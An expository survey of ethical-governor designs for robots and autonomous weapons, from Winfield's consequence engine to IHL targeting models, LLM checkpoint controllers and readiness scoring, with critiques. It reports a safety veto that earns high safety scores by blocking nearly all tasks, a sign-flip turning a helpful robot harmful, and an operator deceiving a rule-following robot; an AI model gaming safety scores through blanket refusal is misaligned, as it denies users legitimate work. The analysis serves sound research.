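*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a consequence engine that receives the positions of the robot and everyone nearby from a tracking system. For each action the robot could take next, the engine runs a short simulation of the robot, the other agents and their surroundings. An evaluator then scores the danger to the robot and each of the other agents from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). The table shows the scores when a person is walking toward a hole.

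| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into person before the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, person falls in |

If the person would be equally safe whatever the robot did, the robot may take any action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it must take the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here that action is to move ahead and to the right, which causes a collision with the person. A governor with a simple prohibition on hitting people would have blocked that move unless someone had thought of this case and written an exception.

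Winfield explained on Robohub that the engine specifies only "what not to do". In this example, though, it rules out three of the four actions, which effectively selects the fourth. Arkin's firing rule allows only attacks that an order requires. But in a weapon, an engine that also counted the harm from inaction could rule out holding fire and leave an attack nobody had ordered as the only option.

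In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield gives a practical reason for basing a robot's ethics on consequences, which is that a simulator can estimate them. He finds it much harder to see how to build a robot whose ethics rest on duties. Arkin's team had already programmed duties, though only in simulation.

### The robots and the hole

Winfield and his colleagues tested the engine with small wheeled robots called e-pucks, in an arena measuring 2.2 by 1.8 meters with a virtual hole 60 centimeters square. One robot had the engine. The others, which stood in for humans, could avoid obstacles but could not detect the hole.

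The simulator ran on a laptop at about 600 times real speed, and the engine started afresh every half second. With each simulation covering the next 10 seconds, it could compare about 30 actions:

0.5 × 600 / 10 = 30

On its own, the robot avoided the hole every time. In every trial with one "human" heading for the hole, the robot left its route and moved into the human's path, making it swerve away. In 33 further trials, the researchers sent two humans toward the hole at once, from equal distances.

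| Humans saved | Runs |
|---|---|
| Both | 3 |
| One | 16 |
| Neither | 14 |

These counts are calculated from the published percentages. The robot saved at least one human in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. Gizmodo, quoting New Scientist, also reports 14 runs in which both fell in, and describes the robot as "fretting over its decision". The robot failed because the engine's scores for the two humans tied, so it tried to reach both and often arrived too late for either. When it saved someone, it was usually because small differences in starting position and timing had made one human appear to be in danger first.

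Even an arbitrary rule such as "help the one on the left" would probably have saved at least one human in most runs. Winfield and colleagues left it out because they thought the choice should rest on ethical grounds instead of engineering ones. A weapon that reached a tie between two attacks could usually hold fire without harming anyone near the targets. But if it were defending a convoy against two attackers, a tie could be as harmful as it was in the arena.

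As in Arkin's tests, the researchers supplied the facts about the environment. Overhead cameras tracked every robot, and the researchers specified which robots counted as human and programmed the hole into the simulator. If someone had moved the hole during a run, the engine would have kept simulating it in its old position.

The engine also projected each human's path as a straight line at their current speed. These projections were slightly inaccurate, but the error shrank as the robot approached because the engine reran the simulation from updated positions every half second. Such corrections help only while the robot can still change what it is doing. A drone can turn away before it releases an unguided bomb, but after that the bomb can't be redirected, even if the next simulation shows a child running toward the target.

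### A model of the human

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, moved the idea to Nao robots, which are humanoids about 60 centimeters tall. They scored outcomes according to Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws, under which a robot must protect humans from harm, obey them and preserve itself, in that order of priority. In four experiments the robot:

- avoided a dangerous spot when nothing else was at stake
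- went there when the human ordered it to
- approached the spot to block a human who was heading for it
- put off an order until it had stopped the human, and then carried it out

The robot predicted the human's behavior using four assumptions: the human walks straight to a goal, is less safe closer to the dangerous spot, stops within half a meter of the robot, and prefers the robot to follow orders. The robot identified the goal by checking which of two tables the human was facing more directly.

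Vanderelst and Winfield call the model of the human potentially the most challenging part of the design. They argue that this model only has to match the robot's complexity and area of use, and they include military robots among the cases where this should be feasible. Whether they are right depends on the weapon, because a gun that defends a ship mostly has to predict the path of a missile, while a drone above a market would have to predict how a frightened crowd will behave.

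### One changed line

In a related experiment from *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) had two Nao robots play a guessing game with two buttons, one of which brought a reward and the other a penalty. One robot had a consequence engine and knew which button was which. The second robot, which stood in for a human, lacked this knowledge and would follow the first robot's advice. The engine predicted where each robot would end up and gave each a score that rose with distance from the wrong button, and a single line of code determined which score counted.

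| Version | Score to maximize | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's | Points to the right button if the human heads for the wrong one |
| Competitive | The robot's own | Goes to the right button itself and ignores the human |
| Aggressive | The human's, with a minus sign | Points to the wrong button if the human heads for the right one |

All three versions used the same simulator. Nallur (2020) notes in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* that even a typing error could reverse such a robot's priorities. Vanderelst and Winfield considered having robots confirm their ethical rules with a secure server, but doubted that this would stop a determined designer or hacker. They concluded that engineering cannot prevent misuse and that governance backed by legislation is needed.

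Someone could also tamper with Arkin's governor by deleting the prohibition on attacking hospitals. The governor would then stop protecting hospitals, but it would not pick them as targets. A misplaced minus sign would make a consequence engine search for the most harmful action available, and a simulator that could predict where civilians would shelter would make that search more effective. A few test scenarios with obvious answers should reveal the misplaced sign before a mission, but a slightly wrong weight would be much harder to find.

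### What model checking proved

Tests like these cover only a small number of situations. Model-checking software explores every possible run of a program and checks whether a given statement holds in all of them. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rewrote the consequence engine so that they could check it this way. Their version keeps the actions that are least bad for humans, then chooses from these the ones that are least bad for the robot.

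They gave the engine four unnamed actions. Each could lead to any combination of four outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision, or the robot in a collision. That makes 16 yes-or-no facts and 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible cases. The checker covered all of them and proved that the engine chooses an action predicted to put a human in the hole only if all the other actions are predicted to do so too.

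This proof covers only predicted outcomes. If the simulator left out the hole, every action would appear equally safe, and the engine would let the human fall in without contradicting the theorem.

A second test shows the difference between a model and the world. Dennis and colleagues put the engine in a simulated five-by-five grid with two humans and a hole in the middle. They could not prove that no human ever fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a human. They proved that a human never fell in if the robot had a safe path to that human and registered the danger. A probabilistic checker then calculated that the first human was always safe and the second fell in about 72% of the time.

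At least one human always survived in the grid, whereas Winfield's physical robots failed to save either human in 14 of 33 runs. The grid was much cruder than the physical arena. Its robot could reach any square in one step and always began by moving to the same far corner. The calculated probabilities were exact for the grid but predicted the physical robots' results poorly.

Dennis and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their engine simulates only one action ahead, so it can't detect that a harmless action leads to a position where every remaining option is bad. It assigns each outcome the same severity in all circumstances, and people have to set its priorities.

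A correctly programmed priority can still have results that nobody intended. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a simulated smart home that followed a rule against using a bad effect as the means to a good one. Its designers had given the use of electricity for lighting a value of −1 and people's safety a value of 10. During a fire at night, people needed light to find their way out, but the home did not evacuate them because the lights counted as a "bad" means to their safety. The designers had not foreseen this result. A proof that the software followed its rules would not have caught the mistake, but checking the rules against a fire scenario did.

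A proof is still useful for a weapon because, if an attack went wrong, investigators could largely rule out an error in the selection rule and examine the predictions and values instead.

### What a combat version would need

Simulation can provide context that a list of conditions lacks, especially about movement. Suppose an ambulance is passing an enemy rocket launcher. A prohibition on attacks near medical vehicles blocks the shot but does not indicate when to try again. A consequence engine could compare firing now, firing in 20 seconds and not firing at all. It might predict that in 20 seconds the ambulance will be clear, a bus now two streets away will have arrived, or the launcher will have fired.

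The engine cannot add facts that the simulator lacks, so a hospital missing from the governor's map would also be missing from the simulation. At a funeral in an open field, the engine might predict exactly who would be inside the blast and still count the mourners as soldiers. Dennis and Fisher (2018) point out that simulation is not an effective way to establish risks to people's free will, because some ethically important facts are not physical outcomes. Similarly, a simulator can predict where a man with raised hands will walk, but someone has to decide whether he is surrendering.

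A combat version would also need a model of how people react. If a missile takes 20 seconds to arrive, a person walking at 1.5 meters per second could be anywhere within 30 meters of where they started, and someone running at 4 meters per second anywhere within 80. People may run from the first explosion, or toward it to help the wounded. Simulating ten possible reactions to each action would have reduced the number of actions the 2014 engine could consider from 30 to three. Faster computers can solve that problem, but designers would still need to know which ten reactions are realistic. Enemies would also adapt. If they learned that the weapon holds fire when it predicts civilian deaths, they could park their launchers beside apartment buildings.

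Designers also have to choose how far ahead to simulate. Ten seconds was enough for a robot approaching a hole, but destroying a bridge might kill people in the blast and keep patients from reaching a hospital for months afterward. A simulation long enough to include those patients has to rely on much weaker predictions.

Finally, the engine must assign a value to every outcome. In the e-puck experiment, it had to do little more than rank a fall as worse than a bump. In combat, it would have to compare harm to civilians, harm to friendly soldiers and the purpose of the mission. If civilians came first in a strict order, as humans do in the version that Dennis and colleagues checked, the weapon would sacrifice a whole platoon to avoid a slight predicted risk to one civilian. A weighted sum would allow trade-offs, but someone would have to set the weights, and Arkin's table of permitted damage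 already has this problem. Nallur writes that no known ethical governor could make the inference that proportionality requires.

Comparing many options creates a further problem. As *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) explains, a system that searches for the best predicted outcome tends to favor actions whose results its simulator predicts too optimistically. Suppose each of 30 possible attacks would kill five civilians, and the simulator has an independent 10% chance of wrongly predicting no deaths for each one. The chance that at least one attack looks harmless is:

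1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

The engine would then choose that attack. A wider search finds more good options if the simulator is accurate, but it also finds more options that the simulator wrongly rates as good.

### Extensions in 2026

Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, extend the governor and the consequence engine from single actions to whole sequences of behavior. Their filter takes the action u₀ that the controller proposes and replaces it with the action u that minimizes:

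(u − u₀)² + η × Ψ(u)

The first term keeps the new action close to the original. Ψ (psi) measures how badly an action breaks the norms, and η (eta) sets the weight given to that violation. Suppose a robot's planned action is to drive past a crowd at 10 meters per second where the limit is 6, and Ψ is the excess speed. With η at 4, the filter lowers the speed to 8, which is still too fast. It lowers the speed to 6 only when η is at least 8. Partial correction may be acceptable for speed, but not for a ban on firing at a hospital, because any shot violates the ban.

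A longer version of the formula adds up rewards and violations over a chosen number of future steps. It can discount later steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, harm 20 steps ahead counts about 12% as much as harm now. Designers can weight all steps equally by setting the factor to 1. The framework also adds a penalty when the system is unsure whether an action is acceptable, and it keeps a running total of norm violations called "mechanical guilt". Arkin's guilt score instead rises when damage exceeds a prediction.

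Batzorig and colleagues tested the filter on four simulated agents crossing a shared space. Without it, agents came too close to each other in 18.7% of time steps, compared with 17.9% when each agent considered only its own norms. The figure fell to 2.4% when the filter also covered pairs of agents and the whole group, while task completion fell from 96.4% to 91.5%. This could matter for drones that attack together, since two strikes might each stay within a limit on civilian harm but together exceed it. However, the framework assumes that people can write every norm as a formula in advance, which is easy for a minimum distance between agents and much harder for surrender.

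Some recent systems include a "consequence engine" that does not simulate outcomes. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) shows one in a diagram of a robot's control system, but the software classifies a written description of the task as acceptable or unsafe. It was right about 73% of the time and missed about a third of the unsafe cases. A description such as "move the knife to the table" does not show whether someone's hand is in the way.

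Other researchers have replaced the hand-built simulator with a language model that predicts outcomes in words. In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) use one to check the actions of AI agents that operate computers. It might predict that deleting log files will make a later audit impossible. Their system scored above 97.6% for safety on two sets of tests. They considered step-by-step prediction of long-term risks unreliable, so they had the model evaluate the long-term effect of an action directly.

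In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested vetoes of this kind with four language models. On digital office tasks, the veto raised the safety score of all four. On simulated household tasks, the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe rose for one model, from 20% to 33%, and fell for the other three. In separate tests of prediction alone, several models missed many more risks when they had to look further ahead.

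Zhao and colleagues also reversed the predictions that one model received on the office tasks. Its safety score rose from 85.1 with the original predictions to 90.1, but its task completion score fell from 82.4 to 13.7. Most proposed actions were probably harmless, so reversing the predictions would have blocked nearly everything. A weapon that almost never fired could get a high safety score in the same way, even if its simulator was always wrong. A useful test would have to include both lawful attacks that the engine should permit and unlawful ones that it should block.

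## Later designs: legal reasoning models, language models and readiness scores

A consequence engine can compare many possible attacks, but it needs a rule for choosing among them. *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) takes its rules from international humanitarian law, also called the law of war. Its proposed system scores every available attack before choosing one, whereas Arkin's damage estimator stops at the first weapon that passes.

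### Legal tests on two ratings

The design follows the steps that NATO commanders take before an attack, and it has two halves. The first half receives intelligence reports and lists possible attacks, each a combination of target, weapon and delivery method. It removes attacks aimed at protected people or objects. For the rest, it predicts the possible results, assigns each a probability, and rates each result for military advantage and for the welfare of civilians. The second half applies five tests to these attacks:

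- **Proportionality:** the expected harm to civilians is not excessive relative to the advantage.
- **Minimization:** no other attack has a better ratio of advantage to harm.
- **Choice of target:** no other attack offers the same advantage with less harm.
- **Treaties:** the weapon and its use comply with the treaties the state has joined.
- **Goals:** the attack achieves at least what the commander asked for.

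If several attacks pass all five tests, the system ranks them by military advantage. If none passes, it does not attack. A commander could delegate only some of the tests to software and perform the others personally.

An earlier version of the design, by Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, expresses proportionality as a ratio:

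harm / advantage ≤ p

Here p is the highest ratio that does not count as excessive. Suppose p is 0.2 and the system is comparing two attacks with these invented ratings:

| Attack | Advantage | Civilian harm | Harm / advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile at one truck | 10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Bomb on the whole convoy | 50 | 4 | 0.08 |

Both attacks are proportionate. The minimization test then rejects the missile because the bomb has the better ratio, even though the bomb does four times as much harm. As Kwik and colleagues explain, the law lets a commander turn down a precaution that would sacrifice too much military advantage. Unlike this formula, the law does not forbid the commander from choosing the missile.

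The 2023 version replaces harm with a welfare rating that falls as harm rises, and its proportionality test is "advantage ≤ p × welfare". This is probably a misprint, because an attack that passed would fail if its military advantage increased enough. The test is a single line, so a reader can catch such a mistake. Zurek and his colleagues want the legal tests to be explicit partly so that people can review decisions afterward, though they would accept less transparent methods, such as neural networks, in the first half.

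The treatment of uncertainty could cause a more serious error. The system averages each rating over the possible results, and the paper describes welfare as "inversely proportional" to harm. If engineers took that literally, an attack with equal chances of killing one civilian or 100 would have an average welfare of:

(1/1 + 1/100) / 2 = 0.505

An attack certain to kill two civilians would have a welfare of 0.5, so the system would rate the first attack slightly higher, even though it kills about 50 people on average. Averaging the harm before converting it into a rating would prevent this. The system also ignores outcomes whose probability is below a threshold. With a 5% threshold, it would ignore a 2% chance that a bomb sets off hidden explosives and kills 100 people, as happened in Mosul, even though that chance adds two expected deaths. *Values, Proportionality, and Uncertainty in Military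 Autonomous Devices*, a 2024 position paper, examines how to include uncertainty in the proportionality test.

In this design, the context of an attack affects proportionality only through the two ratings. Zurek and colleagues suggest calculating the ratings with a formula or training software on example results that people have rated. Software trained this way would learn the raters' opinions. Zurek and colleagues point out that every commander would prefer five civilian deaths to ten, but that it is much less clear how much worse it is to destroy a museum full of art than a hotel with civilians inside. They consider the ratings the main technical and moral difficulty, and the legal tests easier.

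They also assume that the filter for protected people and objects works. They expect software to handle easier cases soon, such as telling military aircraft from civilian ones, but acknowledge that recognizing direct participation in hostilities is harder. *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022) reports an experimental test of a formal model for controlling legal compliance. For a complete system, Kwik and colleagues propose measuring the first half's accuracy statistically and checking the second half through formal and legal analysis.

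### A weapon that only looks for reasons to stop

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, give the software a much smaller role. In their "minimally-just" design, people choose the target through normal military procedures, and software in the weapon only checks whether to abort the attack. It compares what the weapon's sensors detect with a short, fixed list of protected symbols, places and behavior, including the red cross and signs of surrender. Planners can also program the locations of schools, hospitals and religious sites. The software does not assess proportionality or decide whether an order requires the attack.

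Galliott and Scholz call Arkin's governor "maximally-just" because it is meant to work out everything that is permissible. They think this extra reasoning creates more opportunities for fatal errors, especially when interests conflict. But they overstate the prototype's complexity by attributing "complex deontic and predicate logic" to it, when it used only propositional logic.

A simple abort function could go into an ordinary guided missile as well as an autonomous weapon. If planners unknowingly aim two of 1,000 missiles at marked hospitals, software that recognizes 90% of the markings and wrongly aborts 1% of the other attacks will on average prevent 1.8 strikes on hospitals and cancel about ten lawful ones. When it fails to recognize a hospital, the result is the same as without the software. This comparison assumes planners check targets as carefully as before, but they might come to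 rely on the software, as some Maven users apparently did.

Most protected people carry no symbol. At the school in Minab, for example, which US databases listed as a military site, the missile's software would have had to recognize the building or its playground. Galliott and Scholz accept that some items on their list are harder to recognize than others. A red cross has a standard shape, but the list also includes surrender, so even this minimal design requires one of the hardest judgments in the law.

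An enemy could also paint a red cross on an ammunition truck. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is perfidy, which the law forbids, and that the weapon would respond only to *unexpected* symbols. Planners who discovered the trick before launch could therefore still attack the truck. But if they wrongly decided that a real ambulance was a fake, the software would not protect it.

Deception can also target the software. In one experiment that Galliott and Scholz describe, a neural network read altered stop signs as speed limit signs every time. Other researchers tested a system that first located the sign in the scene, and it recognized the same signs correctly. Galliott and Scholz call for more research and for shared images of protected symbols, so that many countries can test and improve the software. They report no tests of the design they propose.

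The closest product appears to be Athena AI, Australian software that labels objects in video. In Region (2023), a researcher at the University of New South Wales says it can detect some items "of ethical significance". Inside Unmanned Systems' *Eyes at the Edge* calls the software "battle-tested" because Australian controllers who direct air strikes have used it in "dynamic targeting scenarios", which could mean exercises or combat. In this role, Athena gives information to a person, whereas Galliott and Scholz want software that stops the weapon.

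It is also uncertain how much such labels improve decisions. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes experiments from 2024 in which participants decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without Athena's help. The labels made no significant difference in fairly simple scenes, where participants trusted their own eyes. They might matter more in smoke or at long range, where they could reveal a protected object or mislead someone who has no better information.

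### Language models at a checkpoint

Every rule in Arkin's governor needs a programmer to translate it into fixed symbols. A language model, which processes and generates text, can take a rule in ordinary English. Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration*, used language models to direct drones and ground robots at a simulated military checkpoint with four gates. Their system handles a command such as "Move the drone to the east gate" in four steps:

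1. A search program selects the three rules, out of 30, whose wording best matches the command.
2. A language model receives the command, these rules and the position and status of each device, and writes a list of orders.
3. The same model, with different instructions, judges whether the orders comply with the rules.
4. The devices carry out the orders and report back, and the model judges whether the mission succeeded.

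The search can leave out a rule that matters. In the published example, a drone reports an unknown vehicle approaching the west gate. The program selects rules about inspecting vehicles, identifying occupants and protecting restricted zones. It leaves out the rule on lethal force and the rule that limits the system to observing and reporting if noncombatants may be present. The alert does not mention noncombatants, so a search based largely on shared words is unlikely to select the observe-and-report rule. Arkin's interpreter, by contrast, receives every active constraint. There are only 30 short rules, so engineers could give the language model all of them.

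Solanki and colleagues gave the same ten commands to four small language models, running them on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor, as a unit in the field might have to. Gemma-2B, the smallest, succeeded on all ten and took 4.2 seconds on average. LLaMA-3.1-8B succeeded on eight by a lenient score and seven by a strict one. Qwen-2.5-7B had the lowest success rate and was the slowest, at 6.8 seconds. Its lenient score was 0% for unknown vehicles, simultaneous events and a command that broke a rule.

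Ten commands are too few to establish reliability. A model that failed on 26% of such commands would have about a 5% chance of getting ten in a row right. The lenient score came from the model that wrote the plan, so a low score could reflect a bad plan or harsh grading. When the command was to send everything to the east gate, some models followed it and left other gates unguarded. These plans failed under the strict score but could pass under the lenient one.

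None of the ten commands was to use force, so the experiment did not test the most important rule, which forbids lethal force "unless hostile intent is confirmed by sensor evidence". The rule is easy to read but does not specify what would confirm hostile intent. A car speeding toward the gate might carry a bomber, a driver who missed the sign or a father with an injured child. In the published example, the model receives each device's position and a status such as "observing_vehicle", but nothing about the driver's behavior. Better sensors could add the car's speed and path, but the model would still have to infer the driver's purpose.

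Another rule requires the system to keep to defensive monitoring when intent is ambiguous. This is safer than Arkin's interpreter, where a missing fact can remove an obstacle to an attack. But the rule takes effect only if the model detects the ambiguity, and an overconfident model may miss it.

In *LAWS and the Law* (2024), Schieman, who teaches at West Point, argues that following abstract rules is much harder than it seems because rules differ in kind, their words vary in meaning, and applying them requires reasoning about the whole situation. Language models may handle varied wording better than Arkin's fixed symbols do, but that does not give them the facts about the driver. A test of legal judgment would also have to include decisions to use force. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) proposes a benchmark for legal risk, moral harm and regional bias in language models'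 military decisions.

Hybrid systems combine learned models with explicit rules. Batzorig and colleagues cite GRACE, an architecture that separates reasoning about norms from the pursuit of goals so that people can inspect and challenge its decisions. At the checkpoint, a hybrid could use a learned model to estimate the threat from the car and a logic program to apply the rule on force. The logic program would apply "unless" correctly every time, but its result would depend on the learned model's estimate of whether the driver was hostile. The design by Zurek and his colleagues divides the work similarly.

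### Scoring readiness before deployment

Before using any of these systems, a military would need to know which missions the system can handle. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, created the ASIMOV program to develop a way of measuring this, not to build weapons. The program's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organizations, including Lockheed Martin, Saab and the University of New South Wales, to develop benchmarks for the ethical difficulty of a military scenario and for how ready an autonomous system is to handle it.

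In January 2026, DARPA's ASIMOV page still described the benchmarks as future work and gave no end date. It is unclear whether the program was still active in late 2026.

In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues describe an approach they developed with two Lockheed Martin engineers. The paper is undated, but they probably wrote it after September 2024, because it cites a contract number containing "25", which indicates the US fiscal year 2025.

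Their method starts with an "ethics knowledge graph", a tree of claims with "the weapon acts ethically" at the top. Nobody can test that claim directly, so they divide it into claims that the weapon follows each of the Pentagon's five principles for responsible AI. They keep dividing until each claim is small enough to check against something observable. They then give the weapon an "autonomous readiness level" for each principle, written as a number with optional letters.

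| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The proposed use is illegal |
| 1 | The weapon meets the legal minimum, as a military lawyer defines it |
| Above 1 | It improves on that minimum by some percentage |
| A | It deliberately reduces harm to civilians further than the law requires |
| B | It takes military honor into account |
| C | It offers assurance about the justice of the war itself |
| D | It can reason about context to help with difficult choices |

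The score depends on the difficulty of the mission, the capability of the weapon and the weapon's behavior in simulation. Evaluators rate the first two in advance, using the mission description and documents about the weapon's design and testing. They then simulate many generated variants of the same mission and record in each run what the weapon senses, how it reasons about context and how it decides whether to attack. The paper illustrates the method with the 2009 convoy scenario but reports no scores.

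Simulated variants could improve considerably on the 2009 tests, which supplied correct facts about the target and its surroundings. A generator could blur the camera image, move the taxi or delete the hospital from the map. If every variant still supplied correct facts, a thousand runs would mainly retest the rules. A single score can also hide a pattern in the failures. A weapon that behaved correctly in 990 of 1,000 runs might have failed in all ten that included an unmapped hospital. The share of such runs depends on the generator rather than on how often maps are wrong in war.

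The optional letter D concerns choices in which every lawful option is bad. Arkin and colleagues give the example of child soldiers who are openly hostile. The law may allow a soldier to fire on them in self-defense, but a soldier might look for another way out. It makes sense to treat that kind of reasoning as an addition to legal compliance, though the legal minimum also requires some understanding of context, such as recognizing that a man with raised hands is surrendering. The simulation records context reasoning as evidence for the overall score, so the method can account for this. A weapon could still receive a 1 without a D, and a commander could not tell from the 1 alone which situations the weapon can recognize. The military lawyer who defines the legal minimum would have to specify those situations for each mission.

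## Do these designs assume the understanding they need?

In 2009, Arkin, Ulam and Duncan called accurate target discrimination "a major assumption of this research". Later designs depend on similar assumptions, such as that a robot can recognize an imminent breach of a rule or that a filter for protected people works.

Critics think these assumptions leave out most of the work. Their arguments come from robotics, philosophy and theoretical computer science, and fit together as four premises:

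1. A governor can act only on the facts that other software gives it.
2. Nobody can list in advance all the facts that might matter to an attack.
3. Software cannot reliably establish some of the most important facts, such as surrender and intent.
4. Even with all the facts, applying the law takes judgment that a rule checker lacks.

If all four are true, a governor could reason without error and still permit unlawful attacks, so it would give commanders little reason to trust the weapon.

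### Dependence on other software

Sharkey calls the governor a "back-end system" because it relies entirely on information from other systems, which nobody had yet built. On its own, it cannot tell a baby from a wounded soldier. Sharkey also corrects two legal scholars who cited Arkin's work as an effort to program distinction and proportionality. According to Sharkey, Arkin discussed both principles but only suggested that machines would one day be able to apply them.

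The first premise is true of the prototype, whose interpreter read only the blackboard. But Sharkey gets some details wrong. He writes that the governor "has no inference engine", although the prototype's logic interpreter matched assertions to rules and drew conclusions. He also writes that it has no method for resolving conflicts between laws in new situations, but the prototype had a crude one, in which a prohibition always overrode an obligation.

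These corrections do not help the governor much. Its interpreter could infer from "target is near a cultural landmark" that an attack was forbidden, but it could not infer surrender from a dropped rifle and raised hands unless someone had written a rule for that. Sharkey is right that the governor lacks common-sense reasoning, which is his larger complaint.

Sharkey also objects to the words "ethical", "humane" and "guilt" as descriptions of this software. He considers them examples of what Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, called "wishful mnemonics", program labels that describe what a programmer hopes the code will do. McDermott suggested replacing a label such as UNDERSTAND with "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed that the program understood. In Sharkey's example, a care home owner saves money by turning down the heat until residents develop hypothermia, and the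 law then forces the owner to install a thermostat fixed at a safe temperature. Nobody would call the thermostat ethical. Sharkey worries that politicians and officers who read about ethical robots will expect abilities that the software lacks.

McDermott's test also applies to the governor's assertions. If a programmer renamed "target has surrendered" as G0034 throughout the code, the interpreter would give the same answers. The weapon's ability to recognize surrender depends on the process that posts the assertion, not on the assertion's name. But renaming "target is within the kill zone" would make no difference either, and the software would still compare the two positions correctly. A misleading label is therefore a reason to examine the process behind it, which may work.

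### Deciding in advance what matters

The second premise comes from the frame problem, the difficulty of telling which facts are relevant to a decision without examining all of them. The name originally referred to a narrower problem that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. In ordinary logic, a statement that painting a cup changes its color does not imply that the cup stays where it is, so a programmer has to state that separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains that a program with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N such statements. With 50 actions and 200 properties, that is nearly 10,000. Researchers have largely solved this version by having programs treat things as unchanged unless there is evidence of a change.

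The wider problem, as Wheeler defines it in *Cognition in Context* (2008), is to explain how a system without magical powers can respond to what is relevant when relevance depends on context. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated it in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) with three robots. Each has to rescue its spare battery, which is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb.

The first robot, R1, knows that the bomb is on the wagon, but it pulls the wagon out of the room without inferring that the bomb will come along. Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 has proved that moving the wagon will not change the color of the walls. Their third robot, R2D1, sorts implications into relevant and irrelevant ones, and it is still listing irrelevant ones when the bomb explodes.

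Better probabilities would not have saved Dennett's robots. He imagines that one of them, R1D1, knows the exact probability of every effect, including a 0.997 chance that the bomb will stay on the wagon as it moves. R1D1 would still have to find that number among thousands of useless ones. A weapon could likewise have perfectly calibrated probabilities for everything in view and fail to use the one that should stop the attack.

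Klincewicz (2015), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security*, uses the story to pose a dilemma for Arkin's governor. If the governor examines every possible consequence of an attack, it will sit idle like R1D1. If it does not, it will act rashly like R1 and may kill civilians.

Arkin's prototype would not freeze. With 200 constraints of three conditions each, the interpreter would look up 600 values, which takes a computer a tiny fraction of a second. It is this fast because its designers decided in advance what was relevant and gave the software nothing else to consider. That exposes it to the other half of the dilemma, missing something relevant. At a burial in an open field, for example, the governor would not take the funeral into account because it has no assertion about funerals.

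Dennett discusses AI programs that similarly rely on stock scenarios, which he describes as an attempt to "pre-solve" the frame problems a system is likely to meet. Such programs do well while events follow the expected pattern, but when something else happens they cannot recover until a designer provides for the new case. Arkin's team planned to add prohibitions after reviewing each mission, but that would be too late for anyone killed because a prohibition was missing.

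The second premise is therefore strongest where almost anything might turn out to matter. In chess, the relevant facts are fixed and known beforehand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, critics attribute the past successes of rule-based AI to such narrow domains. Supporters of autonomous weapons can try to confine them to comparably simple settings.

Klincewicz also warns against solving this problem with software that could work out what is relevant in a battle. Such software would be enormously complex, and complex software has more bugs, which hackers can exploit to take over a weapon. He considers such a takeover worse than the crimes that governors are supposed to prevent, but concedes that he takes this comparison for granted. His warning applies more to any system complex enough to replace Arkin's short list of rules than to the list itself, which people can inspect.

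### Connecting words to people and things

Klincewicz describes a separate representation problem. Dennett's robots use a command, PULLOUT (Wagon, Room, t), in which "Wagon" already refers to the right wagon. Dennett could stipulate that connection in his story, but a real robot needs software to make it. Klincewicz finds the same assumption in Arkin's convoy scenario, where the aircraft has already "encountered and discriminated" the enemy and the taxi is "clearly identifiable".

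Engineers can deal with this problem one assertion at a time. A classifier trained on images of tanks connects the symbol "tank" to tanks, and tests can measure how often it is wrong. Coordinates connect "kill zone" to a piece of ground. Assertions about what people want or mean are harder because the evidence is indirect and people may fake it.

In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Gordon Briggs explores this question with an imaginary robot that reasons perfectly about a single rule: never knock down a tower of soda cans that belongs to anyone but the operator. The operator wants to destroy a red tower that belongs to someone else. The designers improve the robot after each failure.

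| What the robot can do | How it still fails |
|---|---|
| Refuse a direct order to knock down the red tower | The operator orders it to drive straight ahead, and it hits the tower |
| Predict that driving ahead will hit the tower | The operator claims its sensor is faulty and the tower is really green |
| Trust its sensors over the operator | The operator claims the owner gave the tower away |
| Disbelieve everything an operator says after an improper order | An honest operator who mixed up two towers cannot correct the mistake |

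The robot applies its rule correctly every time but receives false or incomplete facts. To do better, it would have to infer what the operator knows and intends, an ability called theory of mind. Briggs suggests it could warn the operator that driving ahead will destroy the red tower, so that someone who gave the order by mistake could withdraw it.

A governor that uses outside intelligence has a similar weakness. An informant with a grudge could report a neighbor's house as a weapons store, and the governor would have no basis for rejecting the report. Briggs adds that telling fighters from civilians in a counterinsurgency requires inferring people's intentions.

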